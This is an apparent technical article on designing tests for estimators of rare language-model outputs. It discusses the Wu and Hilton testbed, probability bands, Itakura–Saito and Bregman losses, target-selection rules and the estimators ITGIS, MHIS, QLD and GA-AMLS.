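# Choosing target outputs and input distributions for testing estimators of rare language-model outputs

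## What a test of rare-output estimators consists of

Low-probability estimation means estimating how often a machine-learning model gives a particular output when that output is too rare to appear in an ordinary random sample. AI safety researchers study it because a widely used model receives far more inputs than its developers can test beforehand, and because a change in the kind of input can make a one-in-a-billion failure frequent. To compare the several estimation methods that have been proposed, researchers need cases where the correct probability is already known, which they get by using language models small enough to run billions of times.

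*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced the set of test cases that a 2026 study has since reused. The paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, reported a clear ranking of four methods. The value of that ranking depends on how Wu and Hilton designed the test.

### The problem

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top choice for what comes next. Wu and Hilton always take that top choice, a rule known as argmax sampling, so the model M becomes a fixed function from an input sequence to one token. They then specify an input distribution D, from which inputs x come at random, and pick a target token t. The quantity to estimate is

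Pr[M(x) = t], with x drawn from D.

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the project, Hilton (2025) gives "tree" as an example of a target. The "catastrophe" in this example is simply that "tree" is the model's top output.

The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a short account of Wu and Hilton's paper from the group where they did the work, generalizes the problem by replacing "the output is the token t" with any yes-or-no property that a computer can check, such as the verdict of a program that detects dangerous actions. It acknowledges that single tokens are an unrealistic case, since a developer worried about one token could block it with a filter, whereas the behaviours that cause real worry involve long stretches of generated text or action in the outside world. However, a computer can check for a single token instantly and without dispute.

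Here, only the input is random. Two other papers study random outputs instead. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) fixes one prompt and studies the completions that the model samples token by token. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also samples from the model, and periodically shifts its sampling effort towards partial texts that seem more likely to end in the rare event. The formal difference is small because, as Hilton remarked in reply to a listener's question, one can count a model's random bits as part of its input. It matters more for the estimators, because some of them require the exact probability of every input.

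The obvious way to estimate Pr[M(x) = t] is naive sampling, which means drawing n inputs, running the model on each, and reporting the share that gave t. If the true probability is 10^-7 and n is 65,536, the expected number of hits is 0.0066, so about 993 runs in 1,000 return an estimate of exactly zero. The rest return at least 1/65,536, which is about 150 times too high. Getting within roughly 10% of the truth takes about a hundred hits, and hence about a billion samples. Drawing that many is impractical for a large model but feasible, once, for a tiny one. The tester therefore runs the billions of samples in advance, keeps the result as a reference value, and gives each estimator only a small fraction of that compute.

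### The Wu and Hilton testbed

The models are three transformers, with one, two and four layers. Each has a width of 512 (it represents each token position with 512 numbers between layers) and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. All three were trained on web text and computer code.

Wu and Hilton paired each of their three models with eight input distributions, which gives 24 model-distribution pairs, or cells. The distributions range from strings of hexadecimal characters to jumbled English words. All eight are product distributions, meaning that each token is drawn independently of the others, from a distribution specific to its position.

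The answer key comes from running each model on 2^32 random inputs per cell, about 4.3 billion. One set of inputs covers the whole vocabulary, since every input adds one to the hit count of some token. A token's hit count divided by 2^32 is its reference probability. The key took around 100 billion model runs over 24 cells. The reference probabilities are still estimates, and those for the rarest tokens are based on a handful of hits.

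They then took up to 256 targets at random from each cell, choosing among the tokens with reference probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reused the testbed and breaks its targets down by hit count. The counts add up to 2,048 for the one-layer model, which is eight full sets of 256, but to 1,951 and 1,927 for the two larger models, so some of the larger models' cells appear to have supplied fewer than 256.

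An estimator gets a budget of about 2^16 (65,536) model calls, which is 1/65,536 of the number used to compute the reference value. At this budget, naive sampling usually returns an estimate of zero.

### The estimators

Importance sampling also counts hits, but it draws inputs from a new distribution under which the target comes up more often. It then weights each hit by the input's original probability divided by its new one. If the new distribution makes an input a thousand times more likely, a hit on that input counts as a thousandth of a hit. The weighted estimate is correct on average as long as the new distribution can still produce every input that triggers the target.

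ITGIS (Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling) builds its new distribution one position at a time. It uses gradients to measure how much each possible token at each position raises the target's logit on average, and gives higher probability to the tokens that raise it more. It works well when the logit is close to a sum of contributions from single tokens, but badly when the logit depends on a combination of tokens, for instance when it is high only if the last two tokens are the same.

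MHIS (Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling) weights whole inputs by the target's logit, so it takes combinations of tokens into account. It can't sample directly from the resulting distribution, so it takes a random walk through inputs, replacing one token at a time and using gradients to propose replacements. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a technique for finding prompts that jailbreak a model. MHIS suits targets for which a series of single-token changes, each raising the logit slightly, leads to an input that makes the model output the target.

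Both methods return zero if they never find such an input. The Alignment Research Center gives an example where this must happen, a model that computes the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is designed so that nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because one can treat the outputs as random. This is an argument for activation extrapolation, which never looks for a triggering input. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to the model's activations or logits, and estimates the rare probability from the tail of the fit.

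The simplest version, GLD (Gaussian Logit Difference), records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each sampled input. It then fits a normal distribution to these gaps and computes how often the gap would reach zero. This works for a target whose gaps follow a normal distribution even in the rare tail. According to Hilton, the team found that a Gaussian fitted to the bulk of the logits described their tails poorly, which led to QLD.

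QLD (Quadratic Logit Decomposition) records the model's last internal activation, the vector from which it computes the logits, on ordinary inputs. It splits each vector into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder uncorrelated with that part, then combines every part with every remainder. With 2^16 recorded vectors, this gives 2^32 artificial ones, as many as the real samples in the reference run, and sorting avoids the need to check each one. The estimate is the share of artificial vectors that give the target the highest logit. QLD should work well for a target when the two parts are nearly independent and contribute about equally to the output. Uncorrelated parts can still be dependent, and Parulekar and Liu find that QLD overestimates probabilities, most of all for the rarest targets.

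GA-AMLS (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting), Parulekar and Liu's own method, breaks one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. It starts from 2,000 recorded activations and scores each by the target token's lead, usually negative, over the best rival token. It keeps the top 40%, copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again, and moves the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the cutoff score. It repeats this until the cutoff reaches a lead of zero. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round, so a target with probability 10^-7 takes about 18 rounds. The random moves follow a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to the activations, and the method suits targets for which that fit holds far from the bulk of the data. Where it does not hold, the estimate can be thousands of times too low. Parulekar and Liu trace several such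 failures, most visible on the hexadecimal inputs, to the fitted tail.

Giving these methods the same number of model calls does not equalize their computing time. GA-AMLS does most of its work on stored activations without running the full model, but Parulekar and Liu found that, per target, it took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD and three to seven times as long as ITGIS and MHIS.

### The loss

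The estimates and the reference probabilities span four orders of magnitude, which rules out ordinary squared error: a gross mistake on a target at 10^-9 would vanish beside a slight one at 10^-5. Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss instead. For reference probability p and estimate q it is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

It is zero when q equals p and depends only on their ratio. Take a target with p = 10^-7. An estimate of 10^-8, ten times too low, has p/q = 10 and a loss of 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70. An estimate of 10^-6, ten times too high, has p/q = 0.1 and a loss of 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40. The imbalance grows quickly with the size of the error: a factor of 100 costs 94.4 on the low side and 3.6 on the high side. (The Alignment Research Center's summary prints the formula with the two roles exchanged, which would make overestimates the expensive ones. Parulekar and Liu's derivation agrees with the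 order given here.)

Wu and Hilton also wanted the loss to be a proper scoring rule, meaning that if the true probability p is uncertain, the estimate q with the lowest expected loss is the mean of p. Squared error between logarithms, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally, lacks this property.

### The fitted transformation and the constant baseline

An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the importance-sampling methods produce many zeros. Wu and Hilton therefore transform each method's estimates before scoring them. An estimate x becomes a·x^c + b, with a, b and c chosen to minimise the Itakura–Saito loss against the reference probabilities. A positive b lifts every zero to a small positive value. They fit a, b and c separately for each method in each cell. To score a target, they fit on all the other targets in the cell, so that the target's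 own reference probability cannot influence the fit.

Besides removing zeros, the fit corrects systematic errors in a method's estimates. If a method returns ten times the true value for every target in a cell, setting a = 0.1, b = 0 and c = 1 corrects every estimate, and the method gets a perfect score. The power c can also spread out estimates that are too close together. The score therefore measures how well a method's raw estimates track the differences between targets within a cell, after a correction that requires knowing the true values.

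Parulekar and Liu object to this correction because someone who needs a rare-event estimate in practice has no reference probabilities to fit it to. Their alternative, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, scores the raw estimates and adds a small shift inside the formula to keep the loss finite at zero. But the loss for a zero estimate then depends on the tester's choice of shift. One setting of their loss is the Itakura–Saito loss plus the shift. With the shift they use for that setting, 3.3 × 10^-13, a zero estimate for a target at 10^-7 has a loss of about 300,000. Under the fitted transformation, its loss might be 1 or 2. The same estimates from a method that often returns zero can therefore score acceptably under the fitted transformation and very badly under the shifted loss.

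The transformation also provides the baseline. If a method returns zero for every target in a cell, the fit can only replace all the zeros with one constant. Naive sampling at this budget returns zero for nearly every target, so Wu and Hilton use the best constant in its place; Hilton describes naive sampling on these targets as "just like guessing a constant". The best constant under the Itakura–Saito loss is the mean of the reference probabilities p, and its average loss is ln(mean of p) − mean of ln(p). For targets spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^-9 to 10^-5, the constant is about 1.1 × 10^-6 and the loss about 2.4. A method that scores near 2.4 on such targets provides almost no information about which are rarer.

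The stand-in slightly understates how well naive sampling would do at the top of the probability band. A target with probability 10^-5 has about an even chance of appearing at least once in 65,536 samples, so actual naive sampling would give some information there that a constant does not.

### The published ordering

On this testbed, with this scoring, Wu and Hilton report that both importance-sampling methods beat QLD and that QLD beats GLD, which is barely better than the best constant. Of the two importance-sampling methods, ITGIS does better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger. The Alignment Research Center attributes this to larger models being harder to approximate by adding up the effects of single tokens. These results are averages over the eight input distributions, and performance differs a good deal between distributions.

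There are already reasons to think the ordering needs testing. Parulekar and Liu found a bug in the public code for QLD, a tolerance with the wrong sign that made QLD reject some vectors it should have accepted, and its results improved once they fixed it. When they scored raw estimates with their own loss, the corrected QLD beat both importance-sampling methods on average at all three model sizes. They kept Wu and Hilton's models, input distributions and reference probabilities but changed both the code and the scoring, so the reversal does not show how much each change contributed.

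Other design choices could also change how the estimators rank, and the designer of a new test has to make them before running any estimator. The probability band affects how many zeros the search methods return and how far into the tail the extrapolation methods must reach. The designer also needs a rule for picking targets within the band; a uniform random draw takes whatever mix of easy and hard tokens the vocabulary contains. The input distributions must be chosen too. Product distributions are convenient for the importance-sampling methods because ITGIS is undefined without independent positions, whereas QLD and GLD would run unchanged on any source of inputs. Finally, the designer decides how many targets, distributions and models to use. Wu and Hilton used 256 targets for each pairing of eight distributions with three models, so their thousands of targets all come from the same 24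 pairings.

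## Setting the probability band for the targets

A target is useful for a test only if its probability is high enough to measure with the reference run but too low to measure by naive sampling at the estimators' budget. Wu and Hilton used a band of 10^-9 to 10^-5, a budget of 2^16 model runs, and a reference run of 2^32. The table shows how well five probabilities across that band meet the two conditions.

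| Target probability | Chance of at least one hit in 2^16 runs | Expected hits in 2^32 runs | Relative standard error of the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^-5 | 48% | 42,950 | 0.5% |
| 10^-6 | 6.3% | 4,295 | 1.5% |
| 10^-7 | 0.65% | 429 | 4.8% |
| 10^-8 | 0.07% | 43 | 15% |
| 10^-9 | 0.007% | 4.3 | 48% |

### The upper edge

Wu (2025) explains the budget in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, an undergraduate thesis that contains a version of the study. He and Hilton wanted naive sampling to return almost no positive estimates on their targets, and they note that 2^16 is less than 10^5. The Alignment Research Center likewise says that naive sampling "almost never" produces a non-zero estimate at this budget.

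The inequality guarantees only that the expected number of hits is below one. For a target with probability 10^-5, the expected number is 0.66. The chance of at least one hit in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np), which is 48% for this target.

The claim is closer to true over the band as a whole. If targets are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^-9 to 10^-5, the average chance of a hit is about 6%, so naive sampling would give a positive estimate for around 16 targets in a cell of 256. Nearly all of these would have probabilities above about 3 × 10^-7.

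To keep the chance of a hit at or below 5% for every target, a tester needs e^(−np) to be at least 0.95, so p can be at most 0.0513/n. With n = 65,536, the upper edge is then 7.8 × 10^-7 rather than 10^-5. About 28% of Wu and Hilton's band, on the logarithmic scale, lies above that point. Lowering the upper edge this far would reduce the average chance of a hit to less than 1%.

These figures count the budget separately for each target. ITGIS and MHIS construct a new sampling distribution for every target, so 256 targets require 256 × 2^16 = 2^24 runs, about 17 million. Naive sampling counts hits for the whole vocabulary at once, as the reference run does. With those 2^24 runs for the cell as a whole, it would hit about 62% of targets spread evenly over the band, and the 5% edge would drop to 3 × 10^-9. Counting the budget per target is right for someone concerned about one particular output,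 but someone with a list of several hundred outputs would find naive sampling much more useful than the testbed suggests.

### The lower edge

Finding a rare event takes far fewer samples than measuring its probability. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), which deals with the probability that a model reproduces a training passage almost word for word, makes this point about sampling completions. The same arithmetic applies here. Seeing an event of probability p at least once with 95% confidence takes about 3/p samples. Estimating p with a relative standard error of 10% takes 100/p samples, and a relative standard error of 1% takes 10,000/p. The upper edge of the band depends on how many samples it takes to find a target, and the lower edge on how many it takes to measure the target's probability.

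Over N independent runs, a token of probability p appears Np times on average. Because the token is rare, this count very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The relative standard error of the reference probability is therefore √(Np)/(Np), or 1/√(Np).

With 2^32 runs, a target with probability 10^-9 gets an expected 4.3 hits, plus or minus 2.1. A tester who wants an error of 20% needs 25 expected hits, which only targets above 5.8 × 10^-9 get. An error of 10% needs 100 expected hits, which raises the lower edge to 2.3 × 10^-8. These stricter edges would remove 0.8 and 1.4, respectively, of the four orders of magnitude in Wu and Hilton's band.

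The alternative is to keep the edge at 10^-9 and run the model more. Getting 25 hits there takes 25 billion runs per cell, about six times as many as Wu and Hilton used. Getting 100 takes 100 billion runs per cell, about as many as they used for all 24 cells together.

Wu and Hilton also had to accommodate QLD, which turns n recorded activation vectors into n^2 artificial ones. For a target of probability p to get at least one artificial hit on average, n^2 has to be at least 1/p. At the bottom of the band, that means n^2 of at least 10^9, which n = 2^16 satisfies because its square is 4.3 × 10^9. The budget therefore had to be smaller than 10^5 to rule out naive sampling, and larger than about 32,000 for QLD to work. They fitted the band and the budget to each other with QLD in mind.

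That reach is theoretical, because 2^32 artificial vectors made from 2^16 real ones carry much less information than 2^32 independent samples. In a simplified case, QLD splits each vector into two independent parts, and the target wins exactly when both parts are extreme, which each is with probability √p. For p = 10^-9, each part is extreme about once in 31,600 inputs, so about two of the 65,536 recorded vectors have an extreme first part and about two have an extreme second part. The chance that at least one of the parts is never extreme in the recorded vectors is 24%, and QLD then returns zero.

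QLD does much worse when the split is lopsided. Suppose one part is extreme once in 100 inputs and the other once in 10 million. The target's probability is still 10^-9, but the recorded vectors will almost certainly contain no extreme value of the second part, so QLD returns zero more than 99% of the time. This is why Wu wants a direction for which the two parts contribute about equally.

QLD could be extended to estimate lower probabilities. Wu observes that splitting the activation space into k parts instead of two would give n^k artificial vectors, which for three parts is 2^48, or about 3 × 10^14. This would take more computing time, because the sorting method that lets QLD avoid checking every combination relies on having only two parts, one of them a single direction. He and Hilton also tried replacing one part's recorded values with a fitted normal distribution, which gives a positive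 estimate even when every artificial vector is far from triggering the target, but this did worse than ordinary QLD. Even with a better version of either idea, the testbed would have no targets below 10^-9, because the reference run alone would then set the lower edge.

### Selecting targets on a noisy reference

Wu and Hilton had to select their targets by their reference probabilities, which contain sampling noise. Hits come in whole numbers, so a reference probability of at least 10^-9 means at least 5 hits in 2^32 samples.

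A token whose true probability is 5 × 10^-10, half the nominal edge, gets 2.1 hits on average, but about 7% of the time it gets 5 or more and is included in the test. Its reference probability is then at least 2.3 times its true probability, so an estimator that returns the true probability appears to underestimate. Conversely, a token with a true probability of 2 × 10^-9 should be included, but about 7% of the time it gets 4 hits or fewer and is excluded.

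How much harm this does depends on how many tokens there are on either side of the edge. The Good–Turing formula, a standard correction for rare counts, gives the average true value behind an observed count. If n_k tokens had k hits, then tokens with k hits have a true expected count of about

(k + 1) × n_(k+1) / n_k.

When tokens are spread evenly on a logarithmic probability scale, n_k is proportional to 1/k and the formula returns exactly k. Overestimates and underestimates due to chance then cancel out, so the reference probabilities are right on average. They are too high on average only if tokens become more numerous towards the rare end of the scale.

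Targets in this testbed are only slightly more numerous at lower hit counts. Based on the number of targets Parulekar and Liu report in each range of hit counts, the density of targets on the logarithmic scale is about 1.4 times as high between 5 and 19 hits as between 20 and 49 in the one-layer model, and 1.1 times as high in the other two. This implies a correction of about 0.1 to 0.3 hits, so a token with 5 hits has a true expected count of about 4.7 to 4.9 on average. The estimate is rough because it pools eight input distributions that may differ.

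Correcting the average does not narrow the uncertainty about individual tokens. With an even spread, 90% of the tokens with 5 hits have true probabilities between 4.6 × 10^-10 and 2.1 × 10^-9, a range of more than a factor of four.

Reference noise has a modest effect on the Itakura–Saito loss. An estimator that returned every true probability exactly would still have an average loss of about 0.10 on tokens at 10^-9 that passed the 5-hit cutoff, and around 0.01 over the whole band. Since the best constant estimate scores about 2.4 on such a band, reference noise is far too small to hide a large difference between two methods. It could easily hide a small one, particularly if the tester looks only at the rarest targets.

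The cleanest remedy is to select the targets with one reference run and score the estimators against a fresh one. A token that got in by luck has no reason to be lucky again. This works especially well with the Itakura–Saito loss. If two methods give estimates q1 and q2 for the same target, the difference between their losses is

p(1/q1 − 1/q2) + ln(q1/q2).

The true probability p enters the difference between two methods' losses only as a multiplier. A fresh reference is right on average, so using it in place of p gives the right difference on average, however noisy it is. The difference can be computed even when the fresh run has no hits, which happens about 1.4% of the time for a token with probability 10^-9, because the infinite term −ln(p) is the same for both methods and cancels. This doesn't work for squared error between logarithms. A tester who also uses Wu and Hilton's fitted transformation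 would have to fit it on the first run, because fitting it on the fresh run would add that run's noise to the estimates as well.

A fresh run doubles the amount of sampling, while requiring a minimum number of hits takes no extra samples and makes selection errors much rarer. With a minimum of 25 hits, a token at half the cutoff probability is selected about 0.1% of the time, compared with 7% for the token at half of 10^-9. The drawback is that the minimum excludes the rarest part of the band, which is often the part of most interest.

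The remaining option is to keep all the targets and shrink their reference probabilities with the Good–Turing formula. The reference run provides hit counts for the whole vocabulary, so this also takes little extra compute. The correction would barely change anything in this testbed, but it would matter in a cell where the number of tokens rises steeply just below the edge.

### What filtering does to a comparison

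Parulekar and Liu checked whether reference noise could explain their results. They compared GA-AMLS with QLD on all targets, on targets with at least 20 hits, and on targets with at least 50. The two filters limit the relative standard error to about 22% and 14%, respectively. In each model, 21% to 23% of all targets have fewer than 20 hits.

For this check they used several versions of their Shifted-Power Bregman loss. The main version gives about the same loss to overestimates and underestimates by the same factor. Without the small shift that keeps the loss finite at zero, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of m in either direction has a loss of 2√m + 2/√m − 4, which is 3.0 for a factor of 10 and 16.2 for a factor of 100.

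They also print the average loss for each range of hit counts. Weighting those averages by the number of targets gives the following losses for the three sets.

| Model | Targets kept | QLD | GA-AMLS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One layer | All | 67.3 | 17.3 |
| | At least 20 hits | 45.5 | 17.0 |
| | At least 50 hits | 36.7 | 16.8 |
| Two layers | All | 53.0 | 39.8 |
| | At least 20 hits | 38.3 | 45.5 |
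| | At least 50 hits | 31.1 | 50.8 |
| Four layers | All | 47.1 | 21.0 |
| | At least 20 hits | 33.8 | 21.6 |
| | At least 50 hits | 26.6 | 22.6 |

GA-AMLS stays ahead in the one-layer and four-layer models, although its lead in the four-layer model shrinks from 26 points to 4. In the two-layer model, it falls behind once targets with fewer than 20 hits are removed. Parulekar and Liu therefore do not claim that GA-AMLS performs best in every case under this loss.

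The two-layer result seems to depend on the rarity of the targets rather than on noise in the references. A hit-count filter removes the rarest targets and the noisiest references together. Among one-layer targets with 5 to 19 hits, QLD has an average loss of 138.6 and GA-AMLS has an average loss of 18.2. A single estimate would have to be about 5,000 times too high to get a loss of 138.6. At 5 hits, one standard deviation of reference noise is a factor of about 1.6, which would change a loss of that size by roughly a quarter, too little to account for the gap of 120 between the two methods.

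QLD overestimates the rarest targets most, so its average loss falls when the test excludes them. In the one-layer model, its loss falls steadily as targets become more common, from 138.6 to 14.4 for those with at least 2,000 hits. The other two models show the same pattern.

Two further results support this reading. Targets with 50 to 199 hits are still rare, at roughly 1 to 5 in 100 million, but their references are accurate to within 14%. On these targets, GA-AMLS has a lower loss than QLD in all three models (16.2, 20.7 and 12.3 against 72.8, 50.6 and 44.7). Parulekar and Liu also tried versions of the loss that multiply each target's weight by 1/p or 1/p^2, so that the rarest targets count most. GA-AMLS still had a lower loss than QLD under both weightings, with either filter. Without a filter, these weighted versions would be hard to trust, because the targets that gain the most weight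 have the noisiest references.

GA-AMLS does badly in the two-layer model because of the most common targets in the band. On targets with at least 2,000 hits, meaning probabilities above 4.7 × 10^-7, its average loss is 89.2, compared with 14.9 for QLD. These targets are the best measured in the testbed, with reference errors of about 2% or less, so noise doesn't explain the gap. A 5% limit on naive hits would exclude most of them. Dropping this group and keeping everything rarer gives GA-AMLS the lower loss in the two-layer comparison, 22.0 against 66.8. QLD has the lower loss, 38.3 against 45.5, if the dropped targets are instead those with fewer than 20 hits. Both comparisons use the same estimates and the same loss, and differ only in where the band begins and ends.

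### The width of the band

The distance between the edges also determines how large the losses are. The easiest way to see this is through the best constant, the stand-in for naive sampling. If a method gives the same estimate c for every target, its average Itakura–Saito loss is

E[p]/c + ln(c) − E[ln p] − 1,

where E stands for the average over the targets. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c = E[p], which leaves the baseline loss of

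ln E[p] − E[ln p].

This is zero if all the targets have the same probability and grows as they spread out. Multiplying every probability by ten doesn't change it, since both terms go up by ln(10).

For targets spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from a to b, with L = ln(b/a), the mean is (b − a)/L and the average logarithm is the midpoint between ln(a) and ln(b). The loss works out as

ln[(√(b/a) − √(a/b)) / L],

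which depends only on the ratio of the edges. For Wu and Hilton's four decades it is 2.38. Extending the band upwards to 10^-3 would raise it to 4.28. For two decades it is 0.77, and for a single decade only 0.21.

Wu and Hilton's published losses for the constant range from 1.91 to 2.99, compared with the theoretical 2.38. Tokens in real vocabularies are not spread evenly, and a moderate tilt is enough to produce differences of this size. If the density of targets rises smoothly by a factor of 2.5 from 10^-5 to 10^-9, the constant's loss becomes 2.69. With the opposite tilt, it is 2.02. The constant involves no estimation, so this variation comes entirely from where the targets lie.

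The constant slightly understates how well real naive sampling would do. Suppose that naive sampling gives one value to every target it hits and another to every target it misses, with both values chosen to minimize the loss. By the same calculation, its loss on an even four-decade band would be about 2.24, compared with 2.38 for the constant. This difference doesn't matter for a method that beats the constant comfortably, but GLD barely beats it, so GLD might not beat actual naive sampling. If the band went up to 10^-3, the constant would no longer be a reasonable stand-in for naive sampling, because a target with that probability gets about 65 hits within the budget.

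The band from 5.8 × 10^-9 to 7.8 × 10^-7 satisfies both of the stricter limits, at most a 5% chance of a naive hit and at least 25 expected reference hits. It covers 2.1 decades, and the constant's loss on it is 0.85. The band's width depends on the ratio of the reference run to the budget, so a tester can widen it by reducing the estimators' budget. With a budget of 13,000 model runs, the upper edge rises to 3.9 × 10^-6 and the band covers 2.8 decades. QLD would then make about 170 million artificial vectors, which gives one hit on average at the bottom of the band. With any smaller budget, QLD would in theory average less than one hit on the rarest targets.

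Losses from bands of different widths cannot be compared directly. An estimator might always be wrong by a factor of three, too high for a random half of the targets and too low for the rest. Before any fitted correction, its average Itakura–Saito loss would be 0.67 on any band, because the loss depends only on the ratio of estimate to truth. On Wu and Hilton's four decades, that would be an excellent result, 72% below the constant's loss. It would be only 22% below on the stricter band of 2.1 decades, and on a single decade it would be three times the constant's loss. Anyone who publishes a loss therefore also needs to publish the constant's loss on the same targets. Even then, the ratio of the two losses can be compared only between bands of about the same width.

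## Drawing targets from the band and grouping them by difficulty

After setting the band, a tester must then choose among the tokens inside it. In 22 of the 24 cells that Wu and Hilton tested, at least 256 tokens qualified, and ITGIS and MHIS each need roughly another 65,536 model runs for every extra target. The rule for choosing targets determines how much weight rare and common tokens get in the average loss, and can change which method performs best.

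### Three drawing rules

Wu and Hilton drew targets uniformly from the tokens in the band, so if the vocabulary has more tokens near 10^-9 than near 10^-5, the sample does too. A tester can avoid this by drawing the same number of tokens from each tenfold range of probability. A third option is to draw tokens in proportion to their probability, which is equivalent to sampling from the model until it produces an output in the band.

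The rules can give different results even on a small invented example. Suppose a cell has ten eligible tokens and two methods have the following losses on them.

| Probability of each token | Number of tokens | Loss of method A | Loss of method B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 10^-9 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 × 10^-8 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 × 10^-7 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 × 10^-6 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Method A gets worse as tokens get rarer, while method B is equally mediocre at every level of rarity. The expected average losses under the three rules are below, with the best constant for comparison.

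| Drawing rule | Method A | Method B | Best constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform over tokens | 2.04 | 1.80 | 2.51 |
| Equal numbers per decade | 1.60 | 1.80 | 2.17 |
| In proportion to probability | 0.54 | 1.80 | 0.32 |

Method B has the lower loss under the uniform rule and method A has the lower loss under the other two, although the estimates are the same under all three. The last row also shows why a low loss can mislead. Under the proportional rule, 81% of draws land on the single token at 3 × 10^-6, so a constant close to that value is nearly always right and has a lower loss than both methods. The proportional rule in effect tests little more than one decade of the four-decade band.

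Proportional sampling also runs out of tokens. In a cell with a hundred times as many tokens in the same proportions, 256 draws would include about 207 from the top decade, which has only 100 tokens. The tester would have to repeat some tokens or give up exact proportionality.

The example keeps each method's losses fixed. Under Wu and Hilton's scoring, the losses would also depend on which targets the tester drew, because the fitted transformation minimizes the average loss over those targets.

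In the testbed, the targets were spread evenly enough that drawing equal numbers per decade would probably have changed the overall averages only modestly, but individual cells differ more. The best constant's loss is lowest (1.91) for English words in the one-layer model and highest (2.99) for Python code ending in a colon in the two-layer model. These two cells have clearly different mixes of rare and common tokens, so a method's losses on them are not directly comparable.

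### When the pool runs short

With hexadecimal inputs, only 159 tokens fell inside the band for the two-layer model and 135 for the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton used all of them. This accounts for the whole shortfall in Parulekar and Liu's target counts for these two models.

Using every eligible token removes the randomness of sampling targets, but the tester must still choose how to weight them. Wu and Hilton weighted the eight input distributions equally, so in the two-layer model a hexadecimal target counts 1.6 times as much as any other target. With this weighting, MHIS has a lower average loss than ITGIS (1.653 against 1.696). Weighting every target equally reverses the order, with 1.661 for MHIS and 1.648 for ITGIS, because ITGIS does badly on the hexadecimal inputs (2.67, against 1.50 for MHIS) and they now count for less.

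Both gaps are tiny, so it is sensible to treat the two methods as tied on the two-layer model. Wu and Hilton say that ITGIS does better on smaller models and MHIS on larger ones. They count the two-layer model among those where MHIS does better, but the margin there depends on this weighting. The four-layer result is much more robust because MHIS leads by more than 0.4 under either weighting.

### Equal probability, unequal difficulty

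Sorting targets by rarity also sorts them by difficulty for naive sampling, because the number of samples it needs depends only on the target's probability. For the other estimators, difficulty also depends on how the inputs that trigger a target are arranged.

Suppose inputs have ten positions, each filled independently with one of 100 equally likely tokens. There are 10^20 possible inputs, so any target with probability 10^-8 has exactly 10^12 inputs that trigger it. Three such targets could look like this:

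- **Fixed tokens.** The model outputs the target when the first four positions contain four particular tokens, and each of the four raises the target's logit.
- **Matching tokens.** The model outputs the target when the first four positions repeat the last four.
- **Scattered inputs.** The model outputs the target when a hash of the whole input falls in the lowest hundred-millionth of its range.

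ITGIS should handle the fixed-token target easily. If it learns to give each of the four tokens a probability of one half, one sample in 16 triggers the target, and 65,536 samples give about 4,000 hits with identical weights. It fails on the matching target because the token that helps in the first position depends on the token in the seventh, so no token is better than any other on average. MHIS evaluates one complete input at a time, so it can use this dependence and build up the match one token at a time. As in the SHA-256 example, neither method can do better than naive sampling on the scattered target, although treating the hash as random immediately gives the answer, 10^-8.

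These three targets have the same number of triggering inputs only because all inputs are equally likely. If tokens are weighted by their frequency in real text, as in Wu and Hilton's English and Spanish inputs, a small number of likely inputs can have the same total probability as a vast number of unlikely ones.

For QLD, difficulty depends on how evenly its two parts contribute to the target. Wu and Hilton calculate that, if the parts are independent and normally distributed, a target of probability p takes around p^-1 samples when only one part matters, p^-1/2 when both matter equally, and p^-5/9 when one matters twice as much as the other. At p = 10^-9, these come to a billion, about 32,000 and about 100,000 samples, so only the even split fits within a budget of 65,536.

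More samples would eventually fix that problem, but they did not remove QLD's main source of error. When Wu and Hilton ran QLD far beyond its normal budget, its loss fell and then levelled off above the losses of the importance-sampling methods. They attribute the remaining error to the two parts not being independent. The size of this error can vary between targets of the same rarity.

How hard a target is to estimate depends on the method as well as on the target's probability. In the published results for the four-layer model, the Spanish inputs and the prompts of the form "A for American R for Return" have similar spreads of target probabilities, judging by the constant estimate's losses of 2.64 and 2.50. MHIS does better on the prompts, with a loss of 0.55 compared with 2.19 on Spanish, but ITGIS does better on Spanish, with a loss of 1.66 compared with 2.30 on the prompts.

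### Defining the groups

A tester can still group targets in ways that are likely to matter, as long as the groups aren't based on the results being compared. The simplest grouping is by decade of reference probability. Grouping by hit count is equivalent when every cell has the same number of reference runs. When the runs differ in size, hit count is the better label because it indicates how precise the reference is.

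Target length is the number of tokens the model has to produce, which is always one in Wu and Hilton's testbed. The kind of event is the form of the condition, which can be one token, several tokens in order, several in any order, or a classifier score above a cutoff. Single tokens also vary in type and include ordinary words, numbers, word fragments and pieces of code.

None of these measures how the triggering inputs are arranged, but a reference run can supply such a measure if the tester keeps the inputs that gave hits. Let D be the input distribution and R the distribution of inputs that trigger the target. Every triggering input is 1/p times as likely under R as under D, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence from D to R (the average over R of the logarithm of that ratio) is exactly ln(1/p). For a product distribution, this total splits into two parts:

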